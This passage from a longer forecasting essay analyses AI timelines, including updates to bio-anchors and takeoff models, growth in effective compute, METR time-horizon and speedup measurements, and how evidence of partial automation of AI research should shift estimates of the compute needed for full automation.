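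The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) accounts for METR's revised test and for new models, including Claude Opus 4.6, that had continued the fast trend. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the required time horizon from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

| Median date for an Automated Coder | Before the update | After the update |
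|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 |
| Lifland | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 |

The update doesn't separate the effects of these changes. In the simple table above, lowering the threshold from three years to one shortens the forecast by six to nine months, or by less if doublings are getting faster. Lifland's date moved at least as far as Kokotajlo's without a reported change of threshold, so the faster trend was probably the more important reason. METR's results directly support the faster trend, while the new threshold rests on Kokotajlo's impression of one model.

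Later in 2026, the group added two other ways to set the compute needed for an Automated Coder, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up programmers. It gave the speedup method the most weight, partly because nobody knew what time horizon would be enough, or whether any finite horizon would be.

### Does a measured trend help?

Forecasters can check a measured trend every few months. If the time horizon stops doubling every four months, Kokotajlo and Lifland will have to change their dates. GATE's compute requirement can't be checked early in this way, because the model's share of automated tasks doesn't rise until effective compute reaches the threshold.

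The trend also requires less extrapolation. In the example that starts from one hour, a one-year time horizon is about 4 to 5 OOMs of effective compute away. GATE's default requirement was more than 8 OOMs above the largest run of early 2025, even with the maximum thinking time. Some of this difference comes from programming being a smaller target than all economic work, and the AI Futures Model needs further assumptions to get from programming to all economic work.

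METR may not be able to continue the measurements for long. A task that takes a person a month is expensive to design and to test on people, and Kokotajlo feared that METR would give up by about 2027. Comparisons between short and long tasks are already imperfect, because the people who did the longer ones tended to be more skilled. The measurements may end before forecasters can tell whether doublings are speeding up.

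Forecasting from how much AI speeds up programmers makes the threshold less important. In 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimates were that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponded to a 20-fold speedup. On these estimates, the gain takes 21 months to grow from 1 to 19. Raising the threshold to a 32-fold speedup adds less than four months.

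The forecast depends much more on the estimate of today's speedup than on the threshold. METR measured the speedup at between 1.04 and 1.2, but thought these figures were too low because programmers who rely on AI were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees estimated their own speedup at about 4. The same calculation gives 33 months starting from 1.2 and 13 months starting from 4. Better experiments could settle what today's speedup is.

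## 2026: The forecasts' growth assumptions against the record

By 2026, forecasters had six years of data to check Cotra and Davidson's assumed growth rates against. Scott Alexander made the comparison that February in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, using figures that John Crox had compiled in 2025 from Epoch AI's data and AI companies' plans. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6x a year, while Crox's figure was 10.7x.

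Both forecasters came close on company spending and on the falling price of computing. Their largest error was assuming that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, when the actual gain was about 200%. Effective compute grew by 1.03 OOMs a year, compared with the forecast 0.56, and algorithms account for about three quarters of the difference. Both forecasters also made a smaller error by not allowing for longer training runs.

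### Where the 30% came from

Cotra relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown's 2020 *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They trained six image-recognition programs released between 2012 and 2019 until each matched AlexNet, the leading program of 2012, on the ImageNet test. The 2019 program needed about 44 times fewer FLOP than AlexNet. Efficiency had therefore doubled about every 16 months, or grown 68% a year.

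Her other evidence was broadly similar. The time commercial software took to solve a standard set of planning problems had halved every 13 months for 21 years on unchanged hardware. A colleague's reading of Grace's 2013 *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months.

Cotra then slowed the rate to a doubling about every two and a half years, because researchers could not test a transformative model repeatedly, as they could an image classifier. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. She expected many readers to change her figure.

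Her adjustment explains less than a third of the error. Without it, she would have estimated 68% a year, still far below 200%. The rest came from relying on ImageNet. According to Alexander, later research found that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress varies about tenfold with the difficulty of the task. Matching a 2012 program was easy by 2019, and researchers had already found the simplest improvements. Leading language models attempt things that no earlier model could do, so there is more left to improve.

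Cotra's evidence is enough to explain her mistake about algorithmic progress, since none of her sources would have justified 200%. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suspected that social pressure had more or less fixed her answer in advance, and argued that if she had got algorithmic progress right, she might have adjusted something else to keep the date respectable. Alexander replied that she had little freedom because only one study of the subject existed. That is slightly too strong, since she also cited Grace.

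### Does the corrected date support the requirement?

Alexander reports that Crox put Epoch's growth rates into Davidson's model and got a date of 2030, close to what many forecasters now expect. He also thinks the choice of anchors made little difference, because the highest and lowest roughly cancel out and keeping only the middle one hardly changes the forecast.

Critics replied, with good reason, that estimating the compute requirement was always the hard part, and that nobody has shown Cotra's estimate to be right. Forecasters can check a growth rate against data, but they can't yet observe how much compute full automation takes, because no AI can do every cognitive task. Agreement with current opinion is weak support for a date that is still in the future.

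The corrected date also seems to result partly from a lower compute requirement. In the February 2025 recalculation of the FTM, faster growth alone moved the date only to late 2034. Alexander cites 2030, which matches the mean date of that forecaster, who had also lowered the requirement.

The years-to-go formula shows roughly how much the compute requirement still affects the forecast dates. The dates below use GPT-3's 1e23 FLOP in 2020 as the starting point and the medians of Cotra's three neural-network anchors as the requirements.

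| Requirement (2020 algorithms) | Growth of 3.6x a year | Growth of 10.7x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1e31 FLOP (short horizon) | 2034 | 2028 |
| 3e34 FLOP (medium horizon) | 2041 | 2031 |
| 1e38 FLOP (long horizon) | 2047 | 2035 |

Faster growth reduces the spread between the anchors from about 13 years to 7. Alexander is right that growth was the larger error, but seven years is still a wide spread when the middle date is only five years away.

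He also tries to use METR's measurements to choose between the anchors. AI that isn't AGI can already do tasks that take people hours, so he rules out the anchor with a horizon of seconds. But METR's horizons measure how long tasks take people, not how long a model waits for feedback in training. A model that got feedback on every word may still be able to complete an hour-long task.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research made a more useful criticism in 2022. He argued that Cotra's forecast was overconfident because it gave the compute requirement a very wide distribution but used single values for the price of computing and the progress of algorithms. In the middle row of the table, correcting the algorithmic rate alone makes the date eight years earlier. The published forecast gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median in a typical forecast today.

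### The latest growth rates

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, has newer figures for the physical side of effective compute.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 5x (0.70 OOMs) | The five largest language models at each time since 2020 |
| Computing power per dollar | 1.49x (0.17 OOMs) | The average dollar spent on AI chips since 2023, after inflation |
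| Cost of a training run | 3.5x (0.54 OOMs) | Trend among leading models |
| Algorithmic efficiency | About 3x (0.48 OOMs) | Older estimate from published language models |

Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence interval of 4x to 6x for growth in training compute. Multiplying the growth in cost by the growth in computing per dollar gives 5.2x, which agrees well with the direct figure. The figures cover different periods, so some of the agreement may be chance.

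Computing per dollar was almost flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Because the 49% average covers little more than one change of hardware, growth over the next few years could easily be faster or slower. Cotra assumed about 32%.

The growth figure for algorithms is the weakest. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives about 3x a year, an estimate from fitting a scaling law to the results of many language models released up to 2023. The method treats a newer model as if it had more parameters and data than it does, then finds the yearly increase that best fits the results. It found that the compute needed for a given result halved about every eight months. The 95% confidence interval is 5 to 14 months, which is equivalent to growth of 5.3x to 1.8x a year. The estimate also predates models that reason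 at length before answering.

### The largest training runs

Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated was trained with more than 1e26 FLOP. Grok 4 followed that July at about 5e26 and was still the largest known run a year later. If the largest run had kept growing 5x a year, it would have reached about 5e27 by December 2026. A company may have trained a model with that much compute without disclosing it, but the known runs no longer follow the trend.

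Some of the best models of 2026 used much less compute than Grok 4. In December, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken less than 1e26 FLOP. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), that total includes reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success.

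Vladimir Nesov, a commenter there, pointed out that "most" allows for Anthropic's largest models, Fable and Mythos, to have used more. He guessed about 3e26 for Fable 5 and 1.5e27 for a larger model that Anthropic plans to start training in 2027. Nesov bases his guesses on prices and chip performance, and he had just lowered some earlier ones by a factor of about four because of McCandlish's statement.

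Even an accurate compute total can be hard to interpret. Nesov suspects that some smaller Claude models learned partly from the outputs of a larger one. If so, a smaller model's total leaves out compute that contributed to that model. Chips also usually do twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, and Nvidia's Rubin chips do 4.4 times as many, so two runs with the same FLOP count at different precisions may have used very different amounts of hardware.

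### Effective compute in December 2026

These figures allow a rough estimate of the effective compute of the best public models, measured with 2022 algorithms:

| Step | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical training compute | 1e26 FLOP | 3e26 FLOP | 5e26 FLOP |
| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | 1.8x | 3x | 5.3x |
| Total gain over four years | 11x | 81x | 780x |
| Effective compute | 1e27 FLOP | 2e28 FLOP | 4e29 FLOP |

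The low physical figure is McCandlish's limit, the central one is Nesov's guess for Fable 5, and the high one is Grok 4's. The two inputs are unlikely to be at the same extreme. If their errors are independent, the range narrows to about 2e27 to 2e29, or one order of magnitude on either side of the central estimate, with most of the uncertainty coming from algorithms.

The central estimate is well below the 1.4e29 you get by starting at 1e27 in late 2024 and assuming growth of 12x a year. Both calculations use the same rate of algorithmic improvement, but the physical compute used to train the best models has grown more slowly than the trend. It rose from 2e25 FLOP for GPT-4 to 3e26 for Fable 5 in a little over three years, or about 2.3x a year.

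### Gains that depend on scale

The estimate multiplies physical compute by a single efficiency factor. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) writes this as C = A × T, where C is capability, A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute, and argues that the formula is wrong. Its evidence comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which found that efficiency rose by a factor in the tens of thousands for developers who kept enlarging their training runs. For developers who kept their runs small, algorithms improved at a pace much closer to that of hardware.

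In an extreme alternative, better algorithms help only until A reaches T. If T is 100 in arbitrary units, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but further algorithmic improvements don't help until developers have more compute. Real progress is probably somewhere between the two formulas.

The transformer's advantage over the older LSTM design grew with the 0.18 power of compute. If other improvements behaved the same way, an efficiency gain measured at 1e23 FLOP would understate the gain at 3e26 FLOP by about 0.6 OOMs. Correcting for this would raise the central estimate from 2e28 to about 1e29.

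### What pretraining loss can measure

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published a more direct measure, the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Cotra and Denain found that loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that (2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*).

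The slow period is hard to reconcile with steady efficiency gains. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss as GPT-4, which was nearly three years older. At 3x a year, algorithms should have become about 27 times as efficient in that time. OpenAI may have used the whole gain to train equally good predictors with about 1/27 of the compute, or the gain may have been much smaller. We can't tell which from the loss figures alone.

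The fast period also has more than one possible explanation. gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once. OpenAI's president had described the model released around the turning point in much the same way. If gw is right, the average over the whole period is a better guide than the recent rate. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.76 for a 2026 model, or roughly 0.06 a year.

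Converting loss into effective compute requires knowing how much of the text is unpredictable, because that sets the lowest possible loss. GPT-4's loss was about 0.91. With the exponent from DeepMind's Chinchilla experiments, a fall from 0.91 to 0.76 corresponds to 0.5 OOMs of effective compute if the lowest possible loss is zero, but 1.9 OOMs if it is 0.6.

The central estimate above puts the best models about 3 OOMs ahead of GPT-4, which would imply that the lowest possible loss is about 0.68. But OpenAI expects its models to reach 0.68 to 0.70, so the true minimum is presumably lower, and the estimate may be too high for pretraining alone. This check is loose because it uses Chinchilla's exponent, which comes from smaller models and different text. Mowshowitz also reports a concern that a change in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens may have affected the figures.

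### Reinforcement learning and thinking time

Pretraining loss doesn't capture much of what changed after 2023. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss figures in reply to Pachocki and stressed that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had about the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. Much of that difference came from reinforcement learning.

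The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score, offers a rough way to count such gains. After reasoning models arrived in September 2024, leading models gained 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. If a 6-point gain used to take one year of 10.7x growth in effective compute, two years at the new pace are worth 4.8 OOMs. Starting from 1e27 in late 2024, that gives about 6e31 in December 2026, more than 3 OOMs above the central estimate.

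But of the four capability measures Epoch AI examined, the one it built from the WeirdML V2 benchmark showed no acceleration. On that benchmark, models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, conditions that Epoch suggests recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. If progress on that measure had continued at the old pace of 10.7x a year, the same calculation would give about 1e29.

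Counts of training compute also leave out the compute a model uses to think before it answers, and models may differ in how well they use it. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR offers this difference as a hypothesis for why OpenAI's loss figures show a sharp break in 2026 while broader capability scores don't.

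Even the compute available for thinking is hard to express in FLOP. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6x in a year when its raw computing power grew 2.6x. Running a model depends on more than a chip's peak speed, so the same number of operations can support very different amounts of work.

Raising the upper end of the effective compute range from 2e29 to 6e31 would widen the range from 2 OOMs to 4.4. Uncertainty about what to measure therefore adds about 2.4 OOMs, which is 2.2 years of growth at 12x a year or six years at 2.5x. The lower figures fit Davidson's definition better, because his requirement describes a system that answers without extra thinking time. The higher figure is comparable only to a requirement that counts reinforcement learning and thinking time in the same way.

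### How long compute can keep growing

**Chips.** The supply of new computing power is growing more slowly than the largest training runs have grown. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from about 6x in 2023, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Growth may be slowing further, but the evidence isn't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* found that the total stock has grown faster, at about 3.3x a year since 2022. Growth in the stock should slow towards 2.5x a year if sales keep to their present trend.

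If the largest run grows 5x a year while the world's stock of chips grows 2.5x to 3.3x, the run's share of that stock must rise 1.5x to 2x each year. If that share has room to rise 10x, the run can keep outgrowing the stock for another three to five and a half years. After that, the largest run can grow only as fast as the stock, unless runs last longer.

**Power and buildings.** Sites already in use could support a much larger training run than any known one. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, the largest known AI data centre, has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. At 40% of peak 16-bit speed, it could perform about 5e27 FLOP in 100 days, ten times the total used to train Grok 4. Meta's Hyperion site should have the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, enough for about 1.3e28 FLOP in the same time.

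Hardware was therefore probably not what kept known runs below 1e27 in 2026. Companies also need chips for experiments and for serving customers, and smaller models are cheaper to run. From 1.3e28 in early 2028, growth of 2.5x a year would reach Epoch AI's estimate of 2e29 by the end of 2030. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so companies must soon start building the sites they want to use in 2029.

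Power becomes a more serious constraint around 2030. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) added up the electricity needed for all its projected training runs, found the total for 2030 unreasonably high, and lowered its investment assumptions as a result.

The median scenario has training compute growing 4.6x a year until 2030, when the largest cluster costs $200 billion. Shortages of power and chips then limit investment growth to 20% a year. If computing per dollar keeps improving by 49% a year, training compute would then grow about 1.8x a year. A few disappointing years could hold the largest cluster to $30 billion in 2030, while investors who expect widespread automation could push it to $1 trillion. These extremes differ by 1.5 orders of magnitude of compute, much less than the uncertainty about the compute requirement for full automation.

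Epoch AI calculates that training runs longer than about nine months are a poor use of money. On current trends, leading developers would reach that limit around 2027, with a 90% confidence interval of 2025 to 2029.

**Data.** Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (May 2025) noted that the two largest pretraining runs then known, for Grok 3 and GPT-4.5, had produced models that didn't seem much better than ones trained with far less compute. This might have been because developers were running out of good text, or because more text of similar quality added little. The fall in OpenAI's loss in 2026 is evidence that pretraining had not reached a firm limit. It doesn't settle how much useful data remains, since better methods can lower the loss without new data. Redwood also expected reinforcement learning compute to be harder to scale up than pretraining compute.

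Pachocki proposed that companies agree on levels of pretraining loss and promise not to pass each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Nesov says Anthropic has already voluntarily delayed its next large pretraining run to January 2027. Such limits would slow the growth in effective compute from pretraining more than the growth from other sources. Lorica reports that Anthropic is concerned companies would shift their effort to reinforcement learning or use the time to find better training methods.

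Slower growth in compute could also slow algorithmic progress. If new methods work best in large runs, developers who can't enlarge their runs will gain less from them and may not notice which ones are promising. Suppose growth in training compute falls to 1.8x a year. If algorithms still improve 3x a year, effective compute will take about four years to grow by 3 more OOMs. If algorithmic progress also falls, to 1.5x a year, it will take about seven.

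*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives a reason to expect a milder effect. Researchers may have favoured methods that suit large runs because they expected their runs to keep growing, and might look for different methods if growth stopped. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) also treats METR's view that no bottleneck is in sight as evidence against a severe slowdown. Extra research labour has already made AI progress about twice as fast without a compute shortage holding it back, though he still thinks one could appear later.

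## 2026: Setting and updating a distribution over required compute

Faster growth in effective compute means any given requirement for full automation will be met sooner, but it doesn't show which requirement is right. If effective compute rises tenfold, the remaining gap shrinks by one order of magnitude whether the requirement is 1e31 FLOP or 1e36. To choose between the two figures, forecasters have to look at what AI learned to do with the extra compute. If AI went from being able to do 5% of research tasks to 15% within one order of magnitude, full automation is probably much closer than if it went from 5% to 6%.

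Scaling laws don't show how much compute full automation requires, because they predict a model's loss, and nobody has a reliable way to convert loss into a share of tasks automated. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa names two key uncertainties behind any date: the link between effective compute and automation, and how to measure algorithmic progress.

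### Removing the levels already reached

Forecasters do learn something when developers reach a new level of effective compute and full automation doesn't follow. The simplest update removes all the probability below that level and scales up the rest until it adds to 100%. If F(x) is the original probability that the requirement is below x, and L is the level reached, then:

updated probability = (F(x) − F(L)) / (1 − F(L))

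Suppose two forecasters each have a normal distribution over the base-10 logarithm of the compute requirement. The low forecaster's distribution has a mean of 31 and a standard deviation of 3, and the high forecaster's has a mean of 36 and a standard deviation of 5. These are simpler than Davidson's two distributions but have about the same medians.

If developers have reached 1e28 FLOP, the low forecaster removes the 16% of probability below that level, and the median rises from 1e31 to 1e31.6 FLOP. Originally, 63% of the distribution lay below 1e32, so the chance that the next 4 OOMs will be enough is (63% − 16%) / 84%, or 56%. The high forecaster removes only 5%, the median rises to 1e36.3, and the chance for the next 4 OOMs is 17%.

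The central estimate for December 2026 was 2e28 FLOP with 2022 algorithms, within a range of about 2e27 to 2e29. The table repeats the update for those levels.

| Level reached | Low: removed | Low: new median | Low: next 4 OOMs enough | High: removed | High: new median | High: next 4 OOMs enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2e27 FLOP | 11% | 31.4 | 48% | 4% | 36.3 | 14% |
| 1e28 FLOP | 16% | 31.6 | 56% | 5% | 36.3 | 17% |
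| 2e28 FLOP | 18% | 31.7 | 59% | 6% | 36.4 | 18% |
| 2e29 FLOP | 29% | 32.1 | 69% | 9% | 36.6 | 22% |

Each time developers fail to reach full automation, the median requirement rises, but so does the chance that the next 4 OOMs will be enough, because developers are starting from a higher level of compute. The update does little to settle the disagreement, since the medians are still 4.7 OOMs apart at 2e28.

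Counting reinforcement learning and thinking time gave a much higher estimate of effective compute, about 6e31 FLOP. Ruling out everything below that level would remove 60% of the low distribution and raise its median to 33.5. That would be a mistake if the distribution describes a system that answers without extra thinking time, because the estimate includes thinking time and the distribution would not.

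### Counting the same evidence twice

Applying the same hard cut twice does no harm, because the first cut already removed all the probability below the level. A partial cut, such as Cotra's sliding scale between 1e23 and 1e27 FLOP, removes more probability each time it is applied. If she kept half the probability at some level, a forecaster who applied the same evidence again would keep only a quarter of the original.

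Davidson avoided this by keeping each requirement fixed when his program rejected an impossible draw. With a requirement of 1e31 FLOP, the program rejects 44% of the draws from his range of gaps, and with 1e36 FLOP it rejects almost none. If the program had redrawn the requirement too, 1e31 FLOP would have lost 44% of its probability before rescaling.

Part of that loss might have been justified. The program rejected draws because AI in 2022 couldn't automate even 5% of AI research, which is stronger evidence than the absence of transformative AI in 2020. Davidson's method uses this extra evidence to narrow the gap but not to raise the requirement, so it probably updates the requirement too little.

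It can also be hard to tell which evidence an estimate already includes. According to Epoch AI's guide to Cotra's report, she moved the genome anchor upwards partly because transformative AI had not yet arrived. The February 2025 estimate of 2e32 FLOP worked up from the AI of late 2024, so it already excluded requirements below 1e27 FLOP. Someone updating it in December 2026 should count only what developers have tried since then.

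### Time to learn how to use the compute

Ruling out every requirement below today's level of compute assumes that developers would already have achieved full automation if they had enough compute. Davidson's definition instead allows them two to five years of experiments first. If developers reached a level of compute only this year, the fact that they haven't yet achieved full automation is therefore weak evidence against a requirement just below that level.

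One way to allow for this is to cut the distribution at the level of older models. Cutting at about 1e27 effective FLOP, which the best models had two years ago, removes 9% of the low distribution instead of 18%. Cutting at GPT-4's 2e25 FLOP, from 2022, removes only 3%.

A delay of four years is probably too long for real developers, who enlarge their runs gradually and learn from each one. Many companies have also trained models at the lower compute levels. Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 1e26 physical FLOP by the start of 2027, but far fewer are near the top of the range. The cut to the distribution should therefore be firm at low compute levels and softer near the present level.

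In its Direct Approach model, Epoch AI softens the cut by treating the arrival of transformative AI as a chance event that becomes more likely with more compute:

expected arrivals per year = (compute available / requirement)^0.3

If developers have exactly the required compute, the model's arrival rate is one per year, so there is a 37% chance of no arrival in the first year.

| Requirement compared with the level reached | Chance of no arrival after one year |
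|---|---|
| 100 times lower | 2% |
| 10 times lower | 14% |
| The same | 37% |
| 10 times higher | 61% |
| 100 times higher | 78% |

The forecaster multiplies the original probability of each requirement by the chance in the table, then rescales the results so they sum to 1. For its 2023 update, Epoch AI counted eight years at 1e17 FLOP, two at 1e23 and one at 1e25.

With one year at 2e28, this method leaves the low forecaster with a 3% chance that the requirement is below that level. But it moves the median to 32.0, further than the hard cut does, because it also lowers the probability of requirements somewhat above 2e28. Epoch AI chose the exponent of 0.3 to set how smooth the update should be and didn't estimate it from data, so a forecaster who uses this method should try other exponents.

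### Waiting for full automation is a slow test

By December 2026, about 4% of the runs in Davidson's high-requirement analysis had reached full automation, compared with about 10% in the low-requirement one. The probability of not reaching it by then was therefore 96% under the high-requirement distribution and 90% under the low-requirement one. Since it had not happened, someone who started with equal confidence in both distributions should now give the high one 52% and the low one 48%.

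The simulations assumed slower growth than developers achieved, so they understate how surprising the absence is. The cut at 2e28 FLOP avoids this problem and gives a similar answer. The low forecaster had put 82% of the probability above that level, and the high forecaster 94%. If the two forecasters started with equal odds, the low one now has 47% and the high one 53%.

Several more years without full automation would not settle which distribution is right. Half of the low-requirement runs reach full automation by September 2033, as do about 23% of the high-requirement runs. If full automation hasn't arrived by then, equal odds on the two distributions would become 61% to 39% in favour of the high one.

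Partial automation should provide better and earlier evidence. In the high-requirement analysis, AI had automated 20% of AI research by December 2026 in about a tenth of runs. In the low-requirement analysis, the share is roughly a quarter to a third, estimated by subtracting plausible takeoff lengths from the dates of full automation. If AI has automated 20% of AI research by then, that would favour the low distribution by two or three to one.

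### Has AI reached the milestones?

About a tenth of the high-requirement runs had also reached wake-up, when AI reaches 6% of cognitive tasks, by December 2026. Nobody has measured that share across the economy. Spending is a poor substitute because developers started raising the cost of training runs about as fast as the FTM expects after wake-up without waiting for AI to reach 6%.

METR had unusually deep access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a confidence interval of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing research.

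Outsiders can't fully check this conclusion. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration is progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause. The company says it may soon meet this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that it already has.

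Other measures support the same conclusion but are easier to doubt. In a May survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew people had overestimated such gains before.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Researchers do other work as well, so their total output has grown by less. In July, METR (2026) published a formula for converting one figure into the other. In its simplest version:

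gain in researcher output = 8^β

Here β is the weight of coding in a researcher's output. If β is 1/3, writing eight times as much code doubles that output. This assumes that the extra code is as useful as the old code, which a line count doesn't measure.

The FTM's equation converts a faster pace into a share of tasks automated. It implies that if AI has doubled the research input, it has automated 21% to 50% of tasks, and if AI has raised the input by half, it has automated 13% to 33%.

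These shares may be too low. Research also needs compute for experiments, so doubling labour less than doubles the pace of progress. Kwa attributes at most about a third of the combined effect of labour and compute to labour. At one third, making progress 1.5 times as fast through labour alone takes about three times as much labour. METR's model used a guess of 25% to 50% automation for January 2026.

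So AI has probably automated more than 20% of research at Anthropic. It is less clear whether this is true across the industry, or whether companies would agree on what counts. OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", but FutureSearch, which publishes AI forecasts, gave a 43% chance that the announcement met a stricter version of the milestone, which required the system to be autonomous. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) found that coding agents were speeding up the company's research but remained uneven. IFP, a policy think tank, concluded that the evidence supports rapid automation of AI research but is less informative about how much faster AI will improve as a result.

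### Lower requirement, wider gap or faster growth?

Under Davidson's original best guesses, AI automates 20% of the economy's tasks at 1e32 effective FLOP. If AI has already automated 20% of research at 2e28, it needed 3.7 orders of magnitude less effective compute than that. Research may be easier to automate than other work, but Davidson assumed only a slight difference.

Faster growth can explain why AI reached 2e28 FLOP so soon, but not why it could do so much at that level. It is a good explanation only if the usual estimate of effective compute is much too low. The estimate that counts reinforcement learning and thinking time is 6e31 FLOP, close to the original requirement of 1e32. On that measure, AI is roughly where Davidson's schedule would put it, and the milestone gives no reason to change the requirement.

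On the narrower measure, full automation could require less compute, or the gap between 20% and full automation could be wider. If 20% automation takes 2e28 FLOP and the gap is still 4 OOMs, full automation takes 2e32 FLOP. If full automation still takes 1e36 FLOP, the gap is 7.7 OOMs, near the top of Davidson's range. A gap of 6 OOMs would put the requirement for full automation at 2e34 FLOP.

The next table shows how strongly the milestone favours a low requirement. It gives the chance that AI would have automated 20% to 50% of research at 2e28 FLOP, assuming the FTM's schedule and a gap drawn independently of the requirement.

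| Assumption about the gap and research | If the requirement is 1e31 | If it is 1e36 | Odds for 1e31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap of 1 to 8 OOMs, research as hard as other work | 30% | 4% | 8 to 1 |
| Same gap, research 1 OOM easier | 21% | 16% | 1.3 to 1 |
| Gap of 1 to 12 OOMs, research as hard as other work | 26% | 27% | About even |

The evidence looks strong in the first row and very weak in the others. Davidson also expected high requirements to come with wide gaps, which would weaken the evidence further.

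The wider range is worth taking seriously. The reviewer in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* already thought the gap might exceed 8 OOMs. Kwa's model assumes a range for how quickly automation rises with effective compute, which implies that going from 20% to 99% of research takes between 3.9 and 10.9 OOMs. That range is an educated guess, but it dates from 2026, when AI could already do some of the work.

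A wider gap is therefore at least as good an explanation as a lower requirement, and probably a better one. The uneven performance of coding agents also fits a wide gap. A forecaster might reasonably lower a median of 1e36 by one or two orders of magnitude, but lowering it to 1e31 requires evidence about the hardest tasks as well.

Progress over the next few years should help to show which of the two requirements is closer to the truth. On the FTM's schedule, AI can automate 50% of tasks at 1e30 FLOP if the requirement is 2e32, but at about 4e31 if the requirement is 1e36 and the gap is 7.7 OOMs. If effective compute grows 10x a year, it will reach those levels in late 2028 and early 2030 respectively.

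Such a test needs a fixed list of tasks. Epoch AI has proposed a detailed catalogue of the tasks in AI research, modelled on O*NET, the American government's database of occupations. Researchers could use it to track what fraction of those tasks AI has automated. Kwa suggests another approach, giving older models the work that people now give to newer ones. If models from 2024, 2025 and 2026 all attempted the same tasks, researchers could see how much each OOM had added without waiting for new systems.

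Full automation could still come soon even if the gap is wide, because AI that already does much of the research can help close it. Mowshowitz notes that, on a simple extrapolation of the present acceleration, fully self-improving AI could arrive in less than a year. That extrapolation depends on the acceleration compounding, and it would need to compound for much longer to cover 8 orders of magnitude than 4.

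### If compute growth slows after 2030

A slowdown affects the two distributions very differently. The next table starts from 2e28 FLOP at the end of 2026 and uses the low and high distributions, each cut at that level. Effective compute grows 10x a year until the end of 2030, when it reaches 2e32.

If training compute then grows only 1.8x a year, effective compute grows 5.4x a year if algorithms still improve 3x a year, and 2.7x a year if algorithmic progress falls to 1.5x. This calculation leaves out AI's help with research.

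| Point in the distribution | Growth stays at 10x | Falls to 5.4x | Falls to 2.7x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, 25th percentile | 2028.8 | 2028.8 | 2028.8 |
| Low, median | 2030.4 | 2030.4 | 2030.4 |
| Low, 75th percentile | 2032.2 | 2032.6 | 2033.7 |
| High, 25th percentile | 2032.0 | 2032.4 | 2033.4 |
| High, median | 2035.1 | 2036.6 | 2040.5 |
| High, 75th percentile | 2038.3 | 2041.0 | 2048.0 |

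The low median doesn't move, because developers reach the low requirement before growth slows. The high median moves later by up to five years, so the gap between the medians grows from 4.7 years to 10.1. The high forecaster's 75th percentile moves by almost ten years. Anyone who expects a high requirement should therefore spend as much effort on forecasting growth after 2030 as on estimating the requirement.

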